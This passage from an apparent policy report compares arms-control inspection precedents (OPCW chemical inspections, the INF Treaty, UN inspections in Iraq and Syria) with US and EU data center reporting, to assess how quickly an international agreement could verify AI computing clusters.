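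The inspectors' main analytical instrument, a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, could also reveal a company's recipe, because it separates a sample into its components and identifies them. The OPCW therefore wanted a "blinded" version that would report only chemicals relevant to the convention. Engineers now want something similar for AI, a device that confirms compliance with a rule without revealing the model. The blinded spectrometer was late. At the end of 1997 the OPCW was still doing final tests, and its reference library held less than a tenth of the relevant compounds.

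Inspectors took no analytical equipment on any of the 125 inspections they completed that year. They relied on records, observation and, at weapons sites, the host's own instruments. On 37 of the inspections, the host restricted equipment that members had already approved. Inspectors still rarely take samples at industrial sites, and did so on only six of the 200 inspections in 2024. Data center inspectors could likewise begin by counting chips and reading records while engineers finish the more discreet instruments, although records are easier to falsify than chemical samples.

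### How many sites inspectors reach

Industry inspections grew slowly at first because the weapons sites took priority. In 1997 inspectors visited all 24 declared Schedule 1 facilities but only four Schedule 2 plants, and industry accounted for 8 percent of their days in the field. In 1998 they inspected 94 industrial sites. By the end of 2002 they had carried out 502 industry inspections, including the first inspections of other chemical plants, which the convention had postponed until its fourth year.

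The number of inspections later settled at 241 a year from 2015 to 2019. It fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, then recovered to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to visit every site once at the 2024 rate.

| Type of site | Inspectable sites, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Share visited | Time to visit all |
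|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years |
| Other chemical production | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 years |

Nearly three decades after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, the system is still far from routinely inspecting all declared sites, and it was never meant to do so. Members decided that a small chance of inspection was enough for low-risk plants, and they have kept the budget small. The 200 inspections took 2,223 inspector-days, a year's work for about 19 inspectors under the OPCW's early guideline of 120 field days each per year.

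This is fairly encouraging for AI, because a modest staff could visit every very large data center each year. Inspectors would have to rely on random checks for smaller clusters, and the 2024 chemical inspections show what such checks tend to find. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in the 200 inspections, but 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspectors asked for more information in the declarations. Three other visits were to plants that did not qualify for inspection, because of mistakes in the declarations. Even experienced governments make many errors, and 26 of the 102 states that filed annual declarations on past activities in 2024 missed the deadline.

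### The inspection nobody has requested

Once a member requests a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues' draft instead requires both the United States and China to agree before an inspection can begin.

The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The two sides then have up to 24 hours to negotiate the boundary of the site, and the team should reach it within 36 hours of landing. The state must start recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the landing. Once inside, inspectors normally have up to 84 hours. These limits suit chemical plants, which are hard to clean without leaving traces. A data center operator with a day's warning could truck away many servers before the state had to start recording vehicles.

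As far as the public record shows, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even over Syria. The OPCW again recorded no requests in 2024, although its inspectors still train for such inspections. The right to request one may deter some cheating, but no one has tested whether a powerful state would open a secret site within the time limits.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. For AI, they propose that an unexplained anomaly in computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would remove one political obstacle, but the host would still have to let the inspectors in, and the United States and China would first have to agree on what counts as an anomaly.

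## Inspections that began within weeks or months: the INF Treaty, Iraq and Syria

Both the nuclear and the chemical inspectorates took more than four years to get from an agreed text to a first inspection, but three other efforts moved much faster. American and Soviet inspectors reached each other's missile bases less than seven months after their leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Inspectors entered Iraq within about six weeks of a UN resolution in 1991 and within three weeks of another in 2002. In Syria in 2013 it took 17 days.

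| Case | Decision | First declaration | First inspectors arrive or start work | Sites in the first round | Time to finish the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Signed 8 December 1987, in force 1 June 1988 | Attached to the treaty, updated 1 June 1988 | 1 July 1988 | 161 (130 Soviet, 31 American) | 60 days |
| Iraq, 1991 | 3 April 1991 | 18 April 1991 | Mid-May 1991 | No fixed list | No defined end |
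| Iraq, 2002 | 8 November 2002 | 7 December 2002 | 27 November 2002 | No fixed list, 411 visited | Cut short after 16 weeks |
| Syria | Joined the chemical weapons ban 14 September 2013 | 19 September 2013 | 1 October 2013 | 23 | 21 sites in 27 days, the other two delayed by fighting |

### The INF Treaty: 161 missile sites in 60 days

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, about 2,700 missiles. The most detailed account of the inspections is Joseph Harahan's official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, which Almendron (2019) and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) have put online. It is precise about dates and numbers, though an official history is likely to favor its own agency.

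Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much practice with on-site inspections. The United States had been proposing them to the Soviets for more than 30 years, with little result. A 1986 agreement let 35 countries inspect each other's large military exercises, but they carried out only five inspections in 1987, according to FAS's *A New Treaty, A New Agency*.

The declarations took almost no extra time because the negotiators wrote them into the treaty. An attached memorandum listed the missiles, launchers and support equipment at each site, with the site's coordinates and a diagram of its boundary. It also gave the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile, so inspectors knew what to measure. On 1 June 1988, the day the treaty took effect, the two sides exchanged updated versions. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles at 130 sites and the United States declared 846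 missiles at 31. Negotiators of an AI agreement could do the same with the largest data centers, so that the first declarations would be ready when the agreement was signed.

The United States started planning the inspections before the treaty was signed. In late November 1987 the president's national security adviser, Colin Powell, asked the military for a small task force to work out who would conduct them. Its leader, Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, recalled that there was "no money, no people for a new agency, no structure". The ten-member task force considered putting the inspectorate in either the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency or the Defense Department. The agency had 188 employees and would probably have had to borrow Defense Department staff for up to three years. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people, and the task force thought an inspectorate could be set up there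 in 90 days.

On 15 January 1988, President Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February, and about 40 staff arrived a week later, nearly all from the armed forces. By mid-March the agency had identified 200 inspectors. Lajoie personally chose the 20 team chiefs, most of whom had at least 15 years of service and spoke Russian. He knew there was no time to write full guidance, so he looked for officers whose judgment he trusted.

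Most of the recruits took a short course taught by treaty negotiators and Soviet specialists, and the linguists also took intensive Russian. Mock inspections followed in April and May. The agency then rehearsed a Soviet visit in a final dry run at Redstone Arsenal, a missile depot in Alabama (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*). The Soviets held mock inspections of their own. American officers also visited every listed US site to check that the treaty's diagrams were accurate. Any government could take this simple precaution before filing a declaration.

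Meanwhile, officials from the two countries settled details that the negotiators had deliberately left out of the treaty, such as visas, flight call signs and the format of messages. This took three rounds of talks in Moscow, Washington and Vienna between March and May. Teams needed visas and flight clearances before they could inspect anything.

The first American team landed in Moscow on 1 July, exactly 30 days after the INF Treaty took effect. FAS's *First American Inspections* describes the procedure. The United States gave 16 hours' notice of the team's arrival but did not yet have to name the site. Once the team chief named it, the Soviet hosts had nine hours to get the inspectors there. The team could then stay for 24 hours to count and measure the missiles. The first team finished in about eight hours.

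By 29 August, both countries had inspected every site they were entitled to visit. The 20 American teams had covered 130 sites, about six or seven each. Transport was a large part of the job. The US Air Force flew 85 missions in 60 days to bring teams from Germany and Japan to Moscow and the Siberian city of Ulan-Ude.

The inspectors also stayed permanently at one factory in each country. At Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow, the Soviets had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a slightly larger missile that the treaty allowed. American inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant inside an SS-25, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains. Up to 30 of them could live there and watch the gates around the clock. The Soviets had the same right at a former Pershing missile plant in Magna, Utah, and Los Angeles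 Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that 22 inspectors took up their posts there in early July. Gate monitoring would suit a chip factory or a large data center because it would show whether chips were leaving. It would not help inspectors tell permitted computations from banned ones, because the results leave by cable.

The pace strained the agency's staff, who normally worked 60 to 70 hours a week in the spring of 1988. Within weeks it was clear that the agency had too few support and logistics staff. Congress later stated in a law that INF verification was putting "severe stress" on personnel and that the government needed a database of people with the right technical and language skills. Initial estimates were that inspecting 130 sites and escorting Soviet visitors at 31 would require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

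The treaty gave inspectors no right to visit a place that was not on the list. Each side relied on its satellites and other intelligence to monitor everything else, and these missed some SS-23s, one of the banned Soviet types. East Germany revealed in March 1990 that it had these missiles, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet Union said that it had transferred them before signing the treaty and so had not needed to declare them. There were few of these missiles, and the three countries later destroyed them. A state could make the same argument about AI chips that it had moved to an ally's data centers before signing an agreement, unless the agreement required it to report past transfers.

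### Iraq in 1991: a false declaration in 15 days

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made a lasting ceasefire depend on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, gave Iraq 15 days to declare what it had. It also created a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect everything except the nuclear program, which the IAEA would inspect. Iraq filed its declaration on 18 April, and an IAEA team started work in mid-May. UNSCOM's first chemical weapons inspectors followed in June.

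UNSCOM had no time to recruit an inspectorate, so it borrowed specialists from governments, often for a single mission of a week or two. The inspectors could go to any site in Iraq, declared or not. No state had accepted such broad access in peacetime, and Iraq accepted it only because it had lost a war and was under heavy economic sanctions.

The declaration was false in almost every category. Iraq said it had no program to enrich uranium for weapons. In late June, acting on intelligence, inspectors tried to enter a military site, but Iraq turned them away. They then caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying large pieces of equipment out of another site. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors had already photographed parts of calutrons, electromagnetic devices for enriching uranium. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in early July, about three months after the resolution.

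The missiles took longer. Iraq declared about 50 long-range missiles and hid more than 80. It secretly destroyed most of these in the summer of 1991 and admitted this only in March 1992, when it could no longer fully document what it had destroyed.

For four years, Iraq denied that it had made biological weapons. The best early evidence came from suppliers' sales records, which showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted putting the agents into bombs and missile warheads, and gave the inspectors hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.

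Sales records exposed an Iraqi program that four years of site visits had not, which is encouraging for proposals to find hidden clusters by comparing chip sales with declarations. But Iraq had bought about 200 times what its hospitals needed in a year, whereas a hidden AI cluster might create a discrepancy of only 1 or 2 percent.

### Iraq in 2002: a trained roster and an unprovable claim

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British airstrikes. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. Blix used the wait to train people from several dozen countries and put them on a roster, which had about 300 names by late 2002. Most went back to their normal jobs until UNMOVIC needed them.

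On 8 November 2002, with American forces gathering in the region, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and gave inspectors immediate access to any site. Inspections resumed 19 days later, on 27 November, ten days before Iraq delivered a new declaration of about 12,000 pages. Before the UN withdrew them in March 2003, UNMOVIC's inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that UN inspectors had never visited.

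The roster allowed inspections to start very quickly, but it had taken more than two years to build. It also drew on knowledge from the 1990s, when UNSCOM compiled files on hundreds of Iraqi sites.

In its declaration, Iraq said that it no longer had any banned weapons. Blix told the Security Council that the declaration contained little new evidence and left many old questions open, including some about nerve agent and anthrax that Iraq said it had destroyed. In early March he estimated that resolving the key remaining disarmament tasks would take months, even if Iraq cooperated. The United States and its allies invaded before the inspectors could finish this work. Afterwards an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

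Iraq's central claim was therefore true in 2002, as far as anyone can tell, but more than 700 inspections had not confirmed it. This was largely because Iraq had carried out the secret destruction of 1991 with no witnesses and poor records. The same problem would arise if companies scrapped old AI chips before an agreement and kept no proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's rule that somebody must certify the destruction of broken chips would help only with chips already on a register.

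### Syria in 2013: 21 sites in 27 days

On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces attacked Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened airstrikes. Syria agreed to reveal and give up its chemical weapons to avoid the strikes, under pressure from both the United States and Russia, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

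Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and gave the OPCW a first list of its weapons and sites five days later. The convention would not bind Syria until 14 October, but on 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council approved a special timetable that began at once, and a team reached Damascus on 1 October. The OPCW could move this quickly because it already employed trained inspectors, who had been visiting chemical weapons sites in other countries since 1997.

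By 27 October, in the middle of a civil war, the inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites. The other two were too dangerous to reach. For one, near Aleppo, the OPCW gave Syrian personnel a sealed camera that recorded its position and the time, and confirmed from the footage that the site was empty. Inspectors could use the same method at a data center they could not visit, although the host would control what was filmed.

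The operation was very successful in eliminating the chemicals and production facilities that Syria declared. Syria shipped about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals abroad by mid-2014, and the OPCW has since verified the destruction of those chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities.

### Twelve years of corrections

The list was incomplete, so the OPCW set up a special team in 2014 to resolve the gaps. By October 2024 Syria had amended its original declaration 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. Over the years the team reported 26 unresolved issues, many of them about large quantities of chemical agents or munitions that Syria might never have declared. By May 2026 the team had closed only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

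The OPCW blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, three years after Syria's declared stockpile left the country. As *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out, Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again. Inspectors could not determine which by visiting declared sites.

President Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 locations may have had some role in the program, in addition to the 26 that Syria has declared. Its teams began visits in March 2025 and had been to 19 locations by January 2026, only four of which Syria had previously declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). At that rate, about 15 undeclared locations in ten months, visiting 100 would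 take more than five years.

The work has been slow for practical reasons. In March 2026 the OPCW pulled its staff out for several weeks because of the war between Iran, Israel and the United States. Evidence has also gone missing. After inspectors visited the Aleppo area in January, the Syrian army opened an investigation into how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from one location.

The main discovery came in May 2026, when a team visited several high-priority sites along the northern coast and in central Syria and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By then, the Syrian government had helped with 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages in all.

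After that the formal steps went quickly. In June, Syria expanded its declaration to include a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents and some empty munitions. In August the inspectors checked the inventory and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). These were the first chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014.

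The search is still producing results. In early November a team identified what it believes to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. Later that month Syria announced the destruction, under OPCW verification, of a first chemical missile from the old stockpile, the same agency reported in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

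Even Mohamad Katoub, the new government's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect Syria's declaration ever to be "100-percent accurate", partly because Israeli airstrikes have hit some of the sites (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Syria's new leaders also have to reconstruct a secret program that the previous government ran, whereas South Africa's government had run its nuclear program itself and kept the records.

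The OPCW visited nearly all of the declared sites in less than a month, but after more than twelve years it still can't confirm that the declaration is complete. It made its biggest find only after the government that had hidden the weapons had fallen. The discoveries in Iraq also depended heavily on things the inspectors did not control, such as intelligence tips, suppliers' records and a defector. An AI inspectorate could likewise visit every declared data center in two months and still know very little about undeclared ones.

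### Which of these conditions AI data centers would meet

**Known sites.** The INF inspectors had exact coordinates for 161 sites, and the OPCW had a list of 23. The largest AI data centers would meet this condition well, but clusters of a few dozen or a few hundred chips would not meet it at all. If an agreement covered clusters this small from the start, inspections would look more like the search in Syria since 2025 than the INF inspections in the summer of 1988.

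**Borrowed staff.** The United States was able to fill its INF inspectorate in weeks because the armed forces already employed missile specialists and Russian linguists and could order them to transfer. Governments have fewer people who know how a frontier data center works. Most such experts work for AI companies, cloud providers and chipmakers, which would be the inspected parties or their suppliers. A government could borrow some from its national laboratories, which run large supercomputers, and from its intelligence agencies, although the other side would be wary of intelligence staff. A first round at the largest sites would not take many people. Ten teams of ten, each visiting one site a week, could cover 80 sites in eight weeks. Language skills could be harder to find than enough inspectors, since American teams would need people who can read technical records in Chinese, and Chinese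 teams would need people who can read them in English.

**Settled procedures.** This condition is unmet because no government has yet agreed to inspection rules for data centers. The INF Treaty fixed the notice period, the size of the team, the length of the visit and the minimum size of object that inspectors could look for, and the Syrian mission could follow rules that the OPCW had used for 16 years. The INF rules were fairly easy to write because a missile is large. Inspectors could look inside any structure, container or vehicle big enough to hold one, and the host could keep everything smaller closed. An AI chip fits in a pocket, so a similar rule would let inspectors open almost everything in the building. Governments could reduce the problem by counting whole servers or racks and opening only a random sample, but they would have to negotiate those procedures.

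Iraq and Syria admitted inspectors because they feared military attack. No coalition could put the United States or China under that kind of pressure, so the INF Treaty is the only one of the three cases that resembles an agreement between them. Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted the treaty. The two sides inspected each other's bases at the same time, so neither had to go first, and each had a clear reason to show the other that it was complying. Nothing Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far reflects a shared interest as strong as the one Reagan and Gorbachev had in eliminating the missiles covered by the treaty.

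All three cases met a further condition, which was that the weapons belonged to the state. The United States and the Soviet Union could open their own bases to inspectors, and neither Iraq nor Syria had to pass a law to make private companies report their stocks. Some INF sites, such as the plant in Utah, belonged to contractors, but these were defense firms whose main customer was the government. Most frontier data centers belong to private companies, so the three-year delay in opening American chemical plants is a better guide to how soon inspections could begin, unless the necessary laws are already in place.

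Governments could meet several of these conditions before they reach an agreement. The United States and China could each train inspectors and put them on a roster, as Blix did while Iraq was still refusing to let him in. They could also hold mock inspections at home and check the details they would later declare. These steps don't require the other side's consent, and they cost little compared with a single large data center.

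## National reporting of computing clusters in the United States and the European Union

A government has to find out what AI data centers it has before it can declare them to a rival, and the United States and the European Union have both tried to do this. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department surveyed a small group of AI developers, but President Trump canceled the order behind the survey a year later. The EU required every data center above a fairly low power threshold to report, and nine months after the first deadline it had data from about a third of the sites it estimated existed. Neither effort collected a count of AI chips.

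### The American survey of January 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of reports. Developers of the most capable models had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

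Executive Order 14110 temporarily defined a large cluster as a set of machines in one data center, connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, or half as many if they used lower-precision arithmetic. The 100,000 chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the order required reports on a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would require states to declare even clusters about 6,000 times smaller.

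The Commerce Department could act quickly because it already had the legal power. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense. It also allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, as the department explained in the Federal Register (2024). American officials could therefore have started checking clusters without waiting for Congress, whereas they had to wait for Congress before checking chemical plants.

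The act would be less useful for an international declaration. It prohibits the government from disclosing companies' confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. A president might use that exception to send a list to China, but companies would probably challenge the decision. The act also gives foreign inspectors no right of entry.

The department issued its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. This met the deadline, though the answers came later. The survey went to companies the department had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models, so it could have missed a firm that owned a large cluster and only rented it out. Because the answers are confidential, outsiders don't know how many clusters the companies reported.

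### Quarterly reports that never started

The department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024, more than ten months after the order. Companies would email a notice every quarter if they had, or planned within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above the threshold. The department would then send detailed questions. Companies would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep confirming this for seven quarters.

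The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded clusters with slower links. That exclusion matters more as developers get better at training over slow connections. The new definition also no longer required the machines to be in a single data center, which would have helped to catch developers who link several buildings for one training run.

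The reporting burden looked small. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. However, the topics that the proposal required the questions to cover were all about models. The department could have added questions about chips, but the proposal did not require companies to report the number, type or serial numbers of their chips, which an inspector would need for a baseline inspection.

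The rule would have applied to American companies' foreign branches as well as their sites at home. That makes sense for a survey of American industry, but a treaty would need to settle whether the owner's country or the host country declares a site. Otherwise, an American company's cluster in Ireland might be declared twice or not at all.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule, so quarterly reporting never began. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, and a president could order another survey under it as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers. But the answers from early 2024 are nearly three years old and predate many of the largest clusters.

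### Other American records

Newer American rules require some relevant disclosures but do not produce a list of clusters. A 2025 California law requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A Texas law from the same year requires new sites requesting at least 75 megawatts to disclose their backup generators and any similar requests for power elsewhere in the state. Grid operators therefore learn how much power very large sites want, often before construction, but not what chips the sites will use.

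Lawsuits can also stop energy surveys. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, began an emergency survey of how much electricity cryptocurrency miners used. A mining company and an industry group sued, and a judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. Within weeks the agency dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A rushed survey of AI data centers could be stopped in the same way if its legal basis were weak.

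Cloud companies' own records may be the best way for governments to get information about computing clusters quickly. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, note that these companies already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. They think the companies could probably use this data to tell whether a large job is training or inference and to estimate how much computation it used. The most advanced AI research is done by or with a few very large cloud companies, so a government could get most of the information it needs from perhaps a dozen firms. Heim and colleagues warn that some AI developers run their own data centers, and that a company should not be able to avoid the rules by classing its own use as internal.

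### What the European database collects

The EU's reporting rules grew out of concern about data centers' use of electricity and water. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of September 2023 required data centers to report on their performance, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set out the details. The regulation applies to every data center whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough to run about 700 H100s if only the chips' power is counted. Most of these data centers hold ordinary servers.

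The EU published the regulation on 17 May 2024, and operators had to send their first reports by 15 September 2024, 121 days later. The next reports were due by 15 May 2025, and operators must now report every year. The draft AI agreement would give states a similar period, 120 days, to declare and consolidate all their clusters. However, European operators had already known the outline of their duty since the directive passed.

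Each report names the site, its owner, its operator and its municipality. It gives the installed computing power in kilowatts, the floor area, annual energy and water use, the share of renewable energy and the amount of heat reused. It also covers server capacity, storage and data traffic. An inspector could use the location and power figures to decide where to go, but could not tell from these reports whether a two-megawatt hall held AI chips or a bank's payroll servers.

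The rules for publishing the information exempt data centers that serve only defense and civil protection. An AI declaration with the same exemption would leave out some of the sites that a rival government would most want to know about.

### A third of the sites

According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers, or 35 percent, had reported by 20 June 2025, nine months after the first deadline. The figures vary widely by country.

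| Country | Estimated data centers | Data centers that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Other 20 members | 718 | 127 | 18% |

The 35 percent reporting rate (770 of 2,199 sites) is not a true compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the sites are above the 500-kilowatt threshold, and most smaller sites had no duty to report. About a fifth of the 770 sites that reported were not confirmed to be above the threshold. If many of the sites that did not report are below it, the compliance rate was considerably higher than 35 percent.

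Germany's result suggests that national preparation matters a great deal. Germany had passed its own energy efficiency law in November 2023, with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. Without Germany, the EU's share falls to 25 percent. Six countries contributed no usable data, including Estonia, which supplied ranges instead of exact figures for three sites.

The reports also break down the sites by size. The last column of the table is a simple conversion at 700 watts per chip, to give a sense of scale.

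| Installed computing power | Sites that reported | H100s that this much power would run |
|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 101 | 140–710 |
| 500 kW–1 MW | 140 | 710–1,430 |
| 1–2 MW | 185 | 1,430–2,860 |
| 2–10 MW | 217 | 2,860–14,300 |
| Over 10 MW | 55 | Over 14,300 |
| Not given | 72 | Unknown |

Only 55 of the reporting sites were above 10 megawatts. An agreement on clusters of roughly 10,000 H100s and up would therefore cover a few dozen of them at most, while a threshold of 500 kilowatts would cover about 600. The number of very large sites is higher than 55, because some did not report. The Netherlands, for example, had only one reporting site above 10 megawatts, but 31 of its 85 gave no power figure.

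### Why so many reports were missing

Governments were responsible for some of the gaps. No member state could supply a full count of the data centers on its territory. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system to collect it. Poor national preparation had similarly delayed many of the first chemical declarations.

Another cause is that over half of the reporting sites are colocation data centers, whose operators rent out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. These operators may not know what equipment is in the racks, and contracts often forbid them from sharing what they do know. The regulation lets them estimate server capacity for the first two rounds. The problem would be worse under an AI agreement, since an operator who can't measure a customer's server capacity can't list the serial numbers of the customer's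 chips either. The simplest solution would be to require the owner of the chips to report them and the operator to confirm who rents the space.

Operators also had technical trouble with the new system, especially when they tried to upload data for many sites at once. A declaration system for AI clusters would benefit from a trial with a few willing companies before the first deadline.

The reports that did arrive contained errors. The average site reported 17 megawatts of installed computing power but used only 19.8 million kilowatt-hours in the year, an average draw of 2.3 megawatts, or 13 percent of capacity. Sites rarely run that low. The median figures are far more plausible, at 1.3 megawatts installed and a draw of 0.9 megawatts, so a few operators probably used the wrong unit. Inspectors could find such mistakes from a desk, and correcting them before the first visits would save a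 lot of time.

### Secrecy did not bring in the missing sites

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the regulation's confidentiality clause to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In early 2024 both proposed the same new article to keep all information on individual data centers secret, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. An EU official replied that the Commission had analyzed many comments and followed its usual practice. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause may violate EU transparency rules.

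According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. The clause doesn't seem to have persuaded many other operators to start reporting. In April 2026 the Commission's figures still showed about 770 reporting facilities, or 36 percent of those eligible, and it considered only 80 percent of the data accurate and reliable. The facility count is so close to the earlier one that it may be the first-round count repeated.

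The following round was not clearly better. According to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), worries about confidentiality compromised the 2025 reports despite the clause protecting it. The Netherlands published its data first and most openly, which exposed continuing quality problems. AI companies would have more reason to worry under an international system, because a foreign government would receive their data. A confidentiality rule is probably necessary for their cooperation, but Europe's experience suggests that it is not sufficient. Secrecy also prevents journalists and researchers from pointing out missing sites.

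In 2026, three years after the directive, the Commission was still trying to fix the basic reporting rules. Its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would tighten the reporting timetable, clarify what national governments must do and stop requiring data traffic figures, which some operators had found hard to supply. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme based on the reports, and it plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

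The EU AI Act separately requires developers to notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they give this notice when they commit the resources for a training run, before it begins. The Commission therefore receives reports on data centers that omit the chips, and reports on models that do not provide a register of data centers. If it also asked developers where they had trained each model, it could match the two sets of reports and identify most of the sites that matter for frontier AI. This would be a small addition compared with a new survey of thousands of data centers.

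### China

There is little public evidence of what China's government knows about its own clusters. Companies that sell data center services need a telecommunications license from the industry ministry, and large new projects must pass an energy review before construction. The ministry publishes national totals for computing power, so it evidently collects figures from operators. But China has no public register of AI clusters by site, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials keep a private one.

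The Chinese government could probably list the largest sites quickly, since state-owned companies run many of the big data centers and private ones need official approval. Smuggled chips would be harder to list, because their owners have a reason to keep them out of any record that might reach Washington, and local officials who welcomed the investment may prefer not to ask about them. China could therefore produce a list quickly but leave gaps in it, and other governments would have few domestic records to check it against.

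### Independent inventories

Outside researchers already keep lists that could serve as a first check on declarations. The best known for AI is the inventory of frontier data centers kept by the research group Epoch AI. Its analysts combine satellite images, building permits and company announcements. They count and measure the cooling units at a site, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and work out from this how much power the chips can use. The US Commerce Department also cited an Epoch AI survey of large models when it wrote in its 2024 proposal that virtually no existing model exceeded the reporting threshold.

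Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that its lists covered roughly 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Coverage is strongest for very large American sites, where permits are public and companies tend to announce their plans, and weaker for China.

Estimating the number of chips from a site's power adds more uncertainty. Suppose satellite images show a site with 100 megawatts of cooling, give or take 20 percent, and each H100 needs between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts once servers, networking and cooling are included. The site could then hold between 50,000 and 100,000 chips. These figures are illustrative, but with a range this wide, analysts could confirm that a site exists and is roughly the declared size, but could not detect that 10,000 chips were missing from the declaration. The estimate would also be wrong if the building were half empty or held a newer type of chip.

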